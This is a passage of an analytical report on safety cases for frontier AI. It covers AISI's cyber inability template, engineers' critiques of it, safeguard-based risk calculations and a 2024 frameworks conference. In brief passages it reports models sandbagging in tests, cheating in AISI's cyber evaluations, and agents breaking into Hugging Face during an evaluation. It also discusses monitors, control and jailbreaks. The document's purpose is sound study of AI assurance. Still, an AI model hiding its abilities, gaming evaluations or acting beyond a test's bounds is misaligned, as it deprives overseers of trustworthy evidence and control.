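He also spoke on a panel about trust and companies' safety commitments, with a Japanese vice-minister and a research executive from the AI developer Cohere. An official from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) chaired the panel, which reached no firm conclusions. But McDermid was encouraged because the speakers generally accepted that people working on frontier AI could benefit from the expertise of engineers who make software-intensive systems safe. York had asked for much the same thing sixteen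 months earlier, before Bletchley.

In a keynote in Paris, the computer scientist Michael Jordan outlined a new discipline for responsible AI that would combine computer science, statistics and economics. McDermid thought it should also include safety engineering, sociology and ethics, because real AI incidents involve more complicated trade-offs than a two-player game.

The international report created a weaker link with foreign governments. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had nominees on the expert panel for both editions. The United States had one in 2025 but is not among the countries Bengio and colleagues name for 2026. Like McDermid, the nominees reviewed drafts of the report, but they sat on a separate panel and represented their governments rather than their countries' AI safety institutes.

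## The cyber inability template of November 2024

AISI has used assurance methods most directly in its template for a cyber inability argument, which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too poor at hacking to create an unacceptable risk of cyber-attacks. Arthur Goemans, Buhl and Jonas Schuett of GovAI published the template in November 2024 with Korbak, Jessica Wang, Hilton and Irving of AISI.

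Developers were already making this argument without writing it down. A company that tested a model's hacking skills, got low scores and released the model was assuming that the tests resembled real attacks and that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues wanted to state such assumptions explicitly so that others could dispute them. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood type of argument, and cyber-attacks because researchers already had a fairly good idea of the near-term risks. They called the result a proof of concept and accepted that some of its claims could be false.

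### From the overall objective to one attacker

The template's top-level objective is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. A full safety case would divide this into narrower claims that together cover it, on cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. This step is called decomposition in CAE. It works only if the developer has found every major kind of risk, and if several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. In CAE, the writer records such conditions in a side claim attached to the argument. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support this side claim mainly with assessments by governments and other outsiders. The template then develops only the cyber branch.

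The template does not set a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. The paper argues that nobody could reliably evaluate one for frontier AI, so a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. It also leaves the weighing of risks against benefits to whoever sets the threshold.

A second decomposition divides cyber-attacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques already in use, and novel ones, which would use AI in ways that nobody yet knows. A developer can list the main conventional attacks and test a model's ability to help with them, but it can't test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose monitoring for novel attacks after release.

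The cyber inability template treats it as a matter of logic that every attack is either conventional or novel, because the two terms are opposites. Its own definitions leave a gap, however. If security researchers have published a technique that no criminal has yet used, an attack using it is not conventional, because nobody has observed it, and not novel, because the method is known. A developer could close the gap by defining "novel" as everything that is not conventional, but it would then rely on monitoring to cover some attacks that it could have tested in advance.

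On the conventional side, the developer draws up risk models, each combining a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. In the template's running example, the threat actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The harm vector is finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply.

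The non-expert is in the second-lowest of seven tiers, which run from a disgruntled worker with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier up, has one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the AI system cannot raise the non-expert to apprentice level or higher at this kind of attack.

There are far too many combinations of actor, method and target to test them all. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model which cannot help with these is unlikely to be dangerous under the others. This is plausible but not certain, because a model might help a specialist with one difficult step of an attack and still be useless to a data analyst who could not follow its advice. The developer therefore has to justify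 its selection, preferably with outside review. One defeater is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know which risk models matter. Working with national cybersecurity authorities could reduce this problem.

### From the attacker to a test score

No developer can have a data analyst attack a real power station as a test, so the next step replaces the real attack with proxy tasks, which a developer can set safely and on which performance correlates with real skill. For the non-expert, Goemans and colleagues choose two sets of "capture the flag" challenges, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. In each challenge, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Marking is easy because the model either finds the string or does not.

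In CAE this is a substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For it to work, the challenges have to resemble the steps of a real attack on infrastructure, or at least predict success in one. The developer also has to set the pass mark correctly, which requires knowing how people at each skill level would score with only an internet search. If apprentices typically solved 12 of 40 challenges and non-experts solved 4 (invented figures), a score above 12 would be a warning that the model could lift a non-expert to apprentice level.

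Experiments with volunteers are the ideal way to set the pass mark, but volunteers lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers. Goemans and colleagues add two defeaters: evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on, and skills may interact, so that scores on separate tasks understate what the model could do in a whole attack.

The developer then has to decide how to run the test. In a human uplift experiment, non-experts attempt the challenges with help from the model in a chat window. This is closest to the example, but it is expensive and hard to do well. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, with or without hints from a human overseer. The developer needs automated tests too, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker and a chatbot working together. Experts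 have to confirm that the chosen settings cover the risk model.

Only at the bottom does the argument reach a result, such as that the AI system did not score above the apprentice baseline at finding weaknesses. Independent reviewers can check for mistakes in how the developer ran or interpreted the test. But a low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model could do. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen:

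- **Ordinary under-elicitation:** the testers do not try hard enough. Against a sophisticated attacker, they should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. A state may still do better, because it can train the model on secret data.
- **Sandbagging:** extra training on correct solutions should expose skills that the model is hiding, though it can fail if the examples do not suit the model. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

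The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities, an idea that safety engineers later took up.

### What the template took from assurance research

Decomposition and substitution are two of the standard CAE blocks, which are reusable types of argument step. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks by analysing real cases. The other three are concretion, which makes a vague claim more precise; calculation or proof; and evidence incorporation, which attaches evidence to a claim. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on decomposition and substitution. They preferred CAE to GSN because its diagrams are less complicated and they expected readers who were new to both.

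They also acknowledge a debt to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a 135-page report that Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory. It has templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes to a system over time. Bloomfield and his colleagues had in mind a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Philippa Ryan, one of the report's five authors, later co-wrote York's BIG Argument.

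Goemans and colleagues cite the Adelard report for their definition of defeaters and stay close to its wording, but they use defeaters less thoroughly than Bloomfield and colleagues did. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in the summer of 2020 to help find defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. They expected a safety case to grow as its writers answered each defeater with new claims and evidence. The cyber template contains eight defeaters. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some, such as setting cautious pass marks, and leave others to whoever writes a full safety case.

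The two teams also differ on what a template is for. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a template for a will, where the user only fills in the details, with scaffolding that helps users develop their own understanding. They chose scaffolding and discuss at length how to adapt each argument. The cyber template is shorter and more self-contained, which makes it easier for a developer to apply but also easier to fill in without much thought.

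Goemans and colleagues doubted that they could borrow much more from the wider literature on safety cases, which they describe as "only a foundational methodology" that "does not necessarily transfer well" to frontier AI. They had a point about hazards, because Adelard's vehicle has a defined job and a known type of terrain, whereas a general-purpose model has neither. But guidance on how to connect evidence to a claim does not depend on the claim's subject, so the cyber template could have used more of the older work on this.

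In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Bloomfield for feedback, so he was in contact with them before publication. The acknowledgements do not record what he advised, whether the team followed his advice or whether he approved of the finished argument. The CAE parts may not have come from him in person, since the team could have learned the method from print. The team cites three works of which he is the first author, so the influence of his publications is better documented than that of his advice.

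### York's objection to claim C2.2

In claim C2.2, the developer states that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack. Goemans and colleagues support this claim with three items of evidence: the developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if monitoring turns up new risks, and has an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly.

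As part of a wider critique, Feakins and two colleagues at York object that the template supports this claim with evidence "instead of arguments". They think this misses a core feature of safety case notation, in which arguments explain why the evidence justifies the claim.

Goemans and colleagues describe the template correctly. They give numbered arguments for splitting cyber risk into two categories and for splitting conventional attacks into risk models, but none for inferring claim C2.2 from the three items of evidence. Several other claims also lack one, including the claim that the developer has chosen the right risk models.

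As a point about notation, though, the objection is weak. CAE allows a writer to attach evidence directly to a claim, although its guidance discourages it. GSN allows this too, and the York team attach evidence directly to the goals at the bottom of the diagram in their own sample safety case.

The objection is much stronger as a point about reasoning. Under the rule in the Adelard report, evidence should directly demonstrate the claim it is attached to. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that this claim should be an agreed fact, and that the writer should spell out any inference beyond it. A test report on 200 kettles can directly demonstrate that those kettles switched off in time. An emergency protocol can demonstrate that the developer has one, but not that novel attacks pose no risk.

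In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) express the same idea by separating a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which states what it means. A separate step of argument has to connect them. Their note appeared only a month before the cyber template, but Goemans and colleagues cited the 2021 report. AISI's description of a safety case, published three months later, also requires "an argument linking the two".

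C2.2 needs roughly four further claims to bridge the gap. The table sets them beside the support that the template offers.

| Missing claim | Support in the template | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will notice a new kind of attack early. | Monitoring of the system and the threat landscape | Harm may come faster than anyone can notice it. |
| The developer can stop the system from contributing. | The emergency protocol | Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. |
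| The developer will actually do so. | The two protocols | Developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. |
| The harm done before then will be acceptable. | None | It depends on an attack that nobody has seen. |

Goemans and colleagues raise the first three doubts themselves. Without the intermediate claims, however, a reader can't easily tell which part of the reasoning each doubt affects, or notice that the last claim has no support. Even with all four claims, a developer could show only that the risk is acceptable, so "no risk" is too strong a wording for C2.2.

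The Adelard team covered change over time at greater length. They split their main safety claim into one that the system is safe when it enters service and another that it will stay safe, and they wrote a whole template on the subject.

### Cyber capabilities since 2024

AISI published the template expecting it to work for models with low enough capabilities. As test scores approached the danger level, developers would have to worry more about whether the tests were realistic and the pass marks correct, and should have less confidence in the argument.

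Scores rose quickly. AISI measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

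In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated the incident. The break-in is further evidence that the cyber inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. A developer could not credibly argue that a data analyst using models like these would still perform below the level of an apprentice.

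The break-in also falls outside the template's risk models, which all start with a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues had described attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them for later research. A developer could have shown that its model gave no useful help to any human attacker and still missed this danger.

Test scores have also become harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual skill level, while sandbagging lowers the score below it. A score that is too high is the safer error for an inability argument, but both behaviours weaken the link between score and skill that the substitution step depends on.

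Developers of weaker models can still use the template, though perhaps not for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### From inability to safeguards

The main alternative for a capable model is to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. Buhl and colleagues had suggested this for more dangerous systems before the template came out. AISI later published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse and a list of practical questions for developers. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues based an example safety case on these principles, and AISI introduced the case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

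Clymer and colleagues consider a case where an inability argument fails. Their hypothetical developer has tested its AI assistant and found that, without safeguards, it could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse such requests. It also checks users' identities, screens requests and answers with separate classifiers, bans suspicious accounts, pays people to report jailbreaks, and updates its defences every 24 hours. The developer has to show that, with these safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

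The developer begins by hiring a red team to get harmful answers out of the protected assistant, and records how long this takes. Clymer and colleagues turn Irving's condition, that a red team must be capable and motivated, into an explicit claim. The developer supports this claim by hiring people who have bypassed safeguards before, paying them large sums for success, and making sure they own no shares in the company.

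The next task is to work out how far the delay would deter a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues calculate the annual risk as

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time *t* people are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after that time. The developer calculates the risk once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

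Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt slower:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests, *Q* is how many an attacker could make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get round the safeguards. If an attack takes 200 requests and an attacker could make 10 a day, the work would take 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If the safeguards add 80 days, the attacker needs 100 days to reach the same chance of success. The risk falls because fewer people are willing to persist that long.

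This case also contains a version of the step missing from C2.2. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. Both figures are in the same argument, so a critic can challenge either. The written case consists only of nested claims and evidence, with no separate arguments, so York's point about notation would apply to it too, but the underlying reasoning is much easier to follow than in C2.2.

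The drawback is a heavy reliance on numbers. Six months earlier, Goemans and colleagues had refused to connect test results to a numerical risk threshold, but Clymer and colleagues, another team that included AISI staff, made that connection. They concede that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which experts would have to estimate. Cautious estimates would help, but developers that are too cautious may raise false alarms and restrict useful products needlessly.

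This kind of argument is also hard to make for cyber-attacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that when there are many routes to harm, a representative set of test requests will probably be hard to write. They suggest testing the requests that should get past the safeguards most easily, because a user who fails with these will probably fail with the rest. The argument is also hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or can act within days, because the developer would probably not respond in time. Using a model to attack a hospital's network may take far less time than trying to make a pathogen. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

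The developer still relies partly on inability arguments. The example cites as evidence that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, and that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, but after it the developer of a similar model would need strong evidence for the first claim. For models that may act against their developers, the relevant safeguards include internal monitoring. By July 2026, AISI was red-teaming the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally.

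Open-weight models are harder still, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Their developers might argue instead that society has become resilient enough, for example because defenders use AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers reach them. Clymer and colleagues mention this approach but don't include it in their example. The spread of open models would also affect their calculation for closed ones. If attackers can already download a capable model, the risk without the new assistant is higher, so the assistant appears to add less harm even as the total risk grows.

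## The November 2024 conference on frontier AI safety frameworks

On 21 and 22 November 2024, AISI and GovAI held an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, California, for frontier AI developers and outside researchers. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and most still had work to do. Shortly before the conference, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers, noted in its *Issue Brief* on the subject that only a handful of firms had published a framework.

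The conference counts as convening on the scale of closeness. It let assurance researchers speak directly to the people writing the frameworks, though only for a day and a half.

### The call for submissions and the guest list

AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, which announced the event, reproduces the call for submissions. The organisers listed 12 topics, including model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. Two others were how developers could strengthen their frameworks by adapting best practices from other industries, and what they could learn from those industries about internal governance and risk management. The organisers did not mention safety cases in the call, although Irving had published AISI's plan for them four weeks earlier.

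The organisers mainly wanted employees of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. The secondary audience was researchers "such as experts in risk modelling". When the same person asked for more detail, the department replied that it looked for people with a record of high-quality work on the topics in the call, preferably with "hands on experience", and listed the researchers' organisations.

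The list, dated 7 October, contains 44 organisations. Three clearly have a background in safety-critical engineering: City, York and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Dstl may be a fourth, since it paid for Adelard's templates in 2021, though it does many kinds of defence research. Most of the others are AI safety groups, think tanks, AI companies and universities. The list does not include HSE or any aircraft manufacturer, carmaker or aviation regulator.

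The count is rough because the department withheld the names of individuals. A safety engineer could also have come from a large university such as MIT. SRI is not on the list, even though Rushby co-wrote one of the papers. The list may have been incomplete, or the invitation may have gone to Bloomfield at City.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that 100 people from companies, academia and civil society attended, with presentations on 51 accepted papers. Each presentation must have lasted only a few minutes unless the organisers ran many sessions in parallel.

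### The view from aircraft engineering

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe themselves as "neither AI researchers nor developers", though in 1988 both had written about the assurance of AI software. They finished writing up their conference paper on 16 December, three and a half weeks after the meeting.

They think AI assurance could fail by addressing the wrong risks, by using techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or by not explaining its claims clearly to the public. Their standard of comparison is the way engineers develop flight controls, which they simplify to eight steps:

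| Step | Example for an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the pilots |
| 2. Set the system requirements | Keep the aircraft within a certain range of its altitude |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose could pitch down without a command |
| 4. Set the safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including new ones that the safety measures introduce |
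| 6. Specify the system | Describe how the autopilot will work |
| 7. Build and verify it | Show that the finished autopilot meets the specification and the safety requirements |
| 8. Write the assurance case | Argue that all these steps together make the autopilot safe |

Bloomfield and Rushby repeat Rushby's earlier finding that aircraft fail because of faulty requirements (step 5, often combined with mistakes in steps 1 to 4) rather than faulty software (step 7). This holds even though engineers verify the software mostly by elementary methods such as testing and code review. The paper's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down. The engineers had not properly dealt with the hazard of that one sensor failing.

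The developer of a frontier model cannot easily do steps 1 to 5 because it does not know what people will use the model for. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby accept both difficulties and therefore suggest working through all eight steps for a set of representative applications.

They like "guaranteed safe AI" best of the proposals, the approach behind the ARIA programme that later funded York's work on driverless cars, but they find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in it. The missing steps include hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and the most likely to go wrong.

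### What is the system?

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because whether a program is dangerous depends on what it controls. Bloomfield and Rushby think that much of the discussion of AI assurance is instead about a model's general quality. That quality is useful, as good metal is useful to an aircraft builder, but it cannot establish that the system using the model is safe.

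Their first worry is that developers define the system too narrowly. It should include the users, many of whom have no training and will use the model in ways its developer never planned. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes. The summaries may be so good that doctors stop checking them, and then a rare mistake affects a patient's care. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this danger, because it depends partly on the doctors' habits.

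The boundary should also include the infrastructure that delivers the service. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. If a developer's ordinary update could cause a similar accident, that risk would count toward the total society is willing to accept from the service, so the model itself would have to be safer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want frameworks to cover more mundane harms. They coin the term AFGI, for "Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence", and worry that such systems could cause unemployment, poor work and distrust of institutions without anyone intending harm. They describe the Seoul commitments as focused on existential risks from malicious users. This is a little unfair, since the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* mentions misuse only as one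 example of severe risks. But the commitments' emphasis on severe risks leaves out most of the harms Bloomfield and Rushby list.

There is a reasonable case for leaving them out. Hospitals and railways already have regulators who can deal with a bad AI tool, whereas in 2024 few public bodies had any experience with models that might help build a biological weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that a small risk may become intolerable when a model repeats it millions of times, and that no single hospital regulator would see the total risk.

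### How good does it have to be?

The second worry is which risks are tolerable and who decides. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led HSE to publish its reasoning on this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Bloomfield and Rushby stress that such decisions are social and political, and depend on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than in aircraft. By one judgment they cite, people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers.

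Under the Seoul commitments, each company defines its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The conference organisers included the question "Who should set thresholds and why?" in their call for submissions. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a systematic and open assessment of hazards across many applications, so that the choice of risks reflects society's concerns, but they do not propose a threshold for AI.

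Nuclear engineers can't consider every possible accident, so they choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. If the plant survives the worst credible wave, it should survive smaller ones. The cyber template uses similar logic but starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those should be no use for harder ones. Both arguments depend on ranking the cases correctly. Attacks are harder to rank than waves because they can be difficult in several different ways, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that AI developers may struggle to find a set of events that covers enough cases.

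Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish harms by whether anyone can repair them. A company can restart a service after a crash, but it cannot make leaked information secret again. Engineers of critical systems therefore plan for normal operation, an error, a safe shutdown with little loss, and an accident. They try to prevent errors, to catch any error before it causes harm, and to recover if it does. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers should work on detection and recovery as well as on keeping the model in its normal state.

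### What does criticality demand of development?

Criticality is a measure of how much harm a failure could do. In Bloomfield and Rushby's experience, when high criticality means engineers need failure rates thousands of times lower, they have to use different methods, and often a different design, rather than just do the usual things more carefully.

One such design puts a guard around the component that nobody fully trusts. The guard is a simpler program that checks each output or action and blocks the dangerous ones. This design works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model could recommend drug doses while a short conventional program rejects any dose above the legal maximum. Engineers can verify the short program thoroughly without understanding the model.

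A second component can also multiply the protection. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and a guard misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million requests. But if the same wording gets past both, the figure could be as bad as one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume the failures are independent. They expect a second, independently developed system to make the whole safer, but think it is very hard to prove by how much.

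They found no mention of guards or similar designs in the company and national frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak evidence, such as red teaming, and on fixing problems by adjusting the model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

AI safety researchers already knew of the idea. Redwood Research was working with AISI on control, which surrounds an untrusted model with monitors and restrictions. The harder problem is building a good guard for a general-purpose model. Reactor operators can use a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow to tell whether the core is safe, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for everything a chatbot might write. A monitor that can interpret the chatbot's answers will probably be another AI model, and will need its own assurance argument.

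### How much should we trust it?

An assurance case should give both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that judgment. For an aircraft system, they might have 95% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per hour, meaning they expect such judgments to be wrong about one time in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby write that red teaming, random testing and similar methods "deliver very low confidence" because they treat the model as a black box.

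A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small *p*, p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The 200 kettles that switched off in time therefore support a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. They can't rule out that one kettle in 100 would fail. For a failure rate per hour, hours take the place of trials. The table applies the same formula to that target and to two of the illustrative thresholds for AI catastrophes:

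| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment (Clymer and colleagues) | 3,000 complete deployments |
| Less than one in a billion per hour (aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| Less than one in ten million per year (GovAI's sample safety case) | 30 million years |

Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the time needed to demonstrate the aviation figure to 34 years, if the copies fail independently. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Aircraft manufacturers get most of their confidence from understanding how the system works and add to it with testing, so they do not attempt tests of this length.

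The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, that one result does not affect another, that the system stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. It also leaves out anything the testers know about how the system works.

Collecting enough trials may be the easiest part for a general-purpose model, since a service that answers a billion requests a day would collect 3 billion in three days. But at that volume, a failure rate of one in a billion would still mean about one bad answer a day, which is acceptable if the answer is a rude reply but not if it is a working recipe for a pathogen.

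The assumptions are a bigger problem. Attackers choose the requests most likely to succeed, so their requests are not a random sample. A single published jailbreak can cause thousands of failures. Developers update their models, and much of the harm happens where testers cannot see it. A sandbagging model deliberately behaves differently in tests.

Design faults are a further problem. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that methods developed for random failures are poor at finding the design faults that make an AI system fail. A worn switch may fail at any moment, but a flaw in a program causes the same failure whenever certain conditions occur, and testers can run the program for years without meeting them.

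Testing is still useful. One failed test can refute a claim of safety, and some claims don't require showing a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. An inability argument focuses on the easiest attacks, so a few hundred well-chosen tasks may be informative. The calculation is a bigger problem for arguments that safeguards will almost never fail, or that a capable model will almost never misbehave.

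Bloomfield and Rushby's third worry applies here. They think AI assurance lacks theories, meaning worked-out explanations of why a particular kind of evidence supports a particular conclusion. Engineers have such a theory for some software tests, so they know what they can infer when a program passes. In the cyber template, a developer would need a theory of why scores on capture-the-flag challenges predict success against a real power station. The template identifies this step and its weaknesses, but it can't supply the theory.

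A good theory can also replace a great deal of testing. Engineers can argue that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very improbable. A comparable argument for an AI model would show that its design makes some harmful behaviour impossible.

Until such arguments exist, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend more scepticism. They advocate Assurance 2.0, their own stricter form of CAE, and separate "counter-cases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. They would also examine the decision to release a model as they would the model itself, asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it could be reversed.

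### The case for partial arguments

The frontier AI researchers had largely conceded the third point before the conference. In GovAI's October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would probably need "significant research breakthroughs". It was especially hard to predict how frontier models would cause harm because their workings were opaque and their uses open-ended. In AISI's February 2025 post, Buhl and colleagues went further and admitted that nobody could yet argue robustly that a frontier AI system was safe.

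They did not think developers should wait for a theory. In his plan for AISI, Irving had argued that researchers' wide disagreements were a reason to write sketches immediately, because the gaps in a specific argument would show which research to do next. A developer that waited would still release models, but without writing down its assumptions.

This is a good answer to the charge that a sketch is incomplete, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not ask anyone to stop writing sketches. The two sides also want similar documents. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a theory as a standard argument that can serve as a template, ideally one that assessors have approved in advance. AISI's templates have the structure of such an argument but lack its established justification.

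A researcher can publish a sketch with many doubtful steps and learn from the criticism, but a company that relies on the same sketch to release a model has accepted those steps, whether or not anyone has justified them. Bloomfield and Rushby were also concerned that companies new to the field would feel pressure to copy existing frameworks. This could make a provisional argument standard practice before anyone had fixed it.

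### Proceedings and *Emerging Practices*

AISI had announced plans to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions, but it does not seem to have done so. In June 2026 the announcement still did not link to any proceedings, although Bloomfield and Rushby label their paper as coming from the proceedings. GovAI's annual report describes "debate, several areas of consensus, and directions for future work" without naming the areas. It is therefore impossible to tell how the companies at the conference responded to the paper.

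By 10 February 2025, AISI had counted more than 11 frontier AI safety frameworks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published on 5 February, summarised current thinking among companies, governments and researchers on how to write an effective one. AISI presented the 38-page paper as an overview for developers, alongside its paper on safety cases.

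*Emerging Practices* covers risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Bloomfield and Rushby had grouped their recommendations under system engineering, risk analysis and decision-making. Both lists include risk analysis, and guards could count as mitigation. But *Emerging Practices* has no separate area for defining the system, which was the engineers' first question. As a summary of current thinking, it was also better suited to spreading developers' existing practices than to introducing eight steps from aviation.

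The companies' later frameworks are a better test of whether the engineers' points had any effect. In June 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reviewed how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI identified risks. The companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. Identifying risks is step 3 of the eight, and Bloomfield and Rushby had called it one of the most important and failure-prone steps.

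Some frameworks did become broader in 2025, when several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A minority of frameworks cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation, which are closer to the everyday harms that Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind. Most still concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous behaviour. Frameworks also differ in how they define risk thresholds and in the measures developers promise, which range from only pausing development to deleting a model's weights.

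Researchers were still making the engineers' more basic complaints in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that safety practices for frontier AI are often "misaligned with, or may undermine" established risk management. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), published 19 months after the conference, returns to system boundaries. It describes how people could lose control of a model through a combination of ordinary weaknesses: drifting policies, reviewers who trust AI-written code too readily, gaps in monitoring, and slowly eroding oversight. It argues that current approaches to frontier AI risk have little to offer on such interactions, whereas aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have studied them for decades.

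## Safety engineers rework the cyber template

In February 2025, three months after the cyber template came out, six people in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact asked how much confidence anyone could have in the template's conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of CAE, to part of the template. They list the taskforce as their only affiliation and do not give their professions, but they clearly knew the safety standards for car electronics and aircraft software.

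Arcadia Impact started and managed the taskforce, and nothing in the paper suggests that an institute commissioned or paid for the study. Marie Buhl, who moved from GovAI to AISI at about this time, helped plan the work, guided it throughout and commented in detail. Benjamin Hilton of AISI also gave feedback. Both had co-written the template. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, reviewed the study too. On the scale of closeness this counts as advice, although here the institute's staff advised outsiders.

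### An argument without gaps

In Assurance 2.0, the steps of a safety case should be deductive, whereas most safety cases use inductive steps. The writer adds a side-claim, and if it and the subclaims are all true, the claim above them must also be true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that any non-deductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

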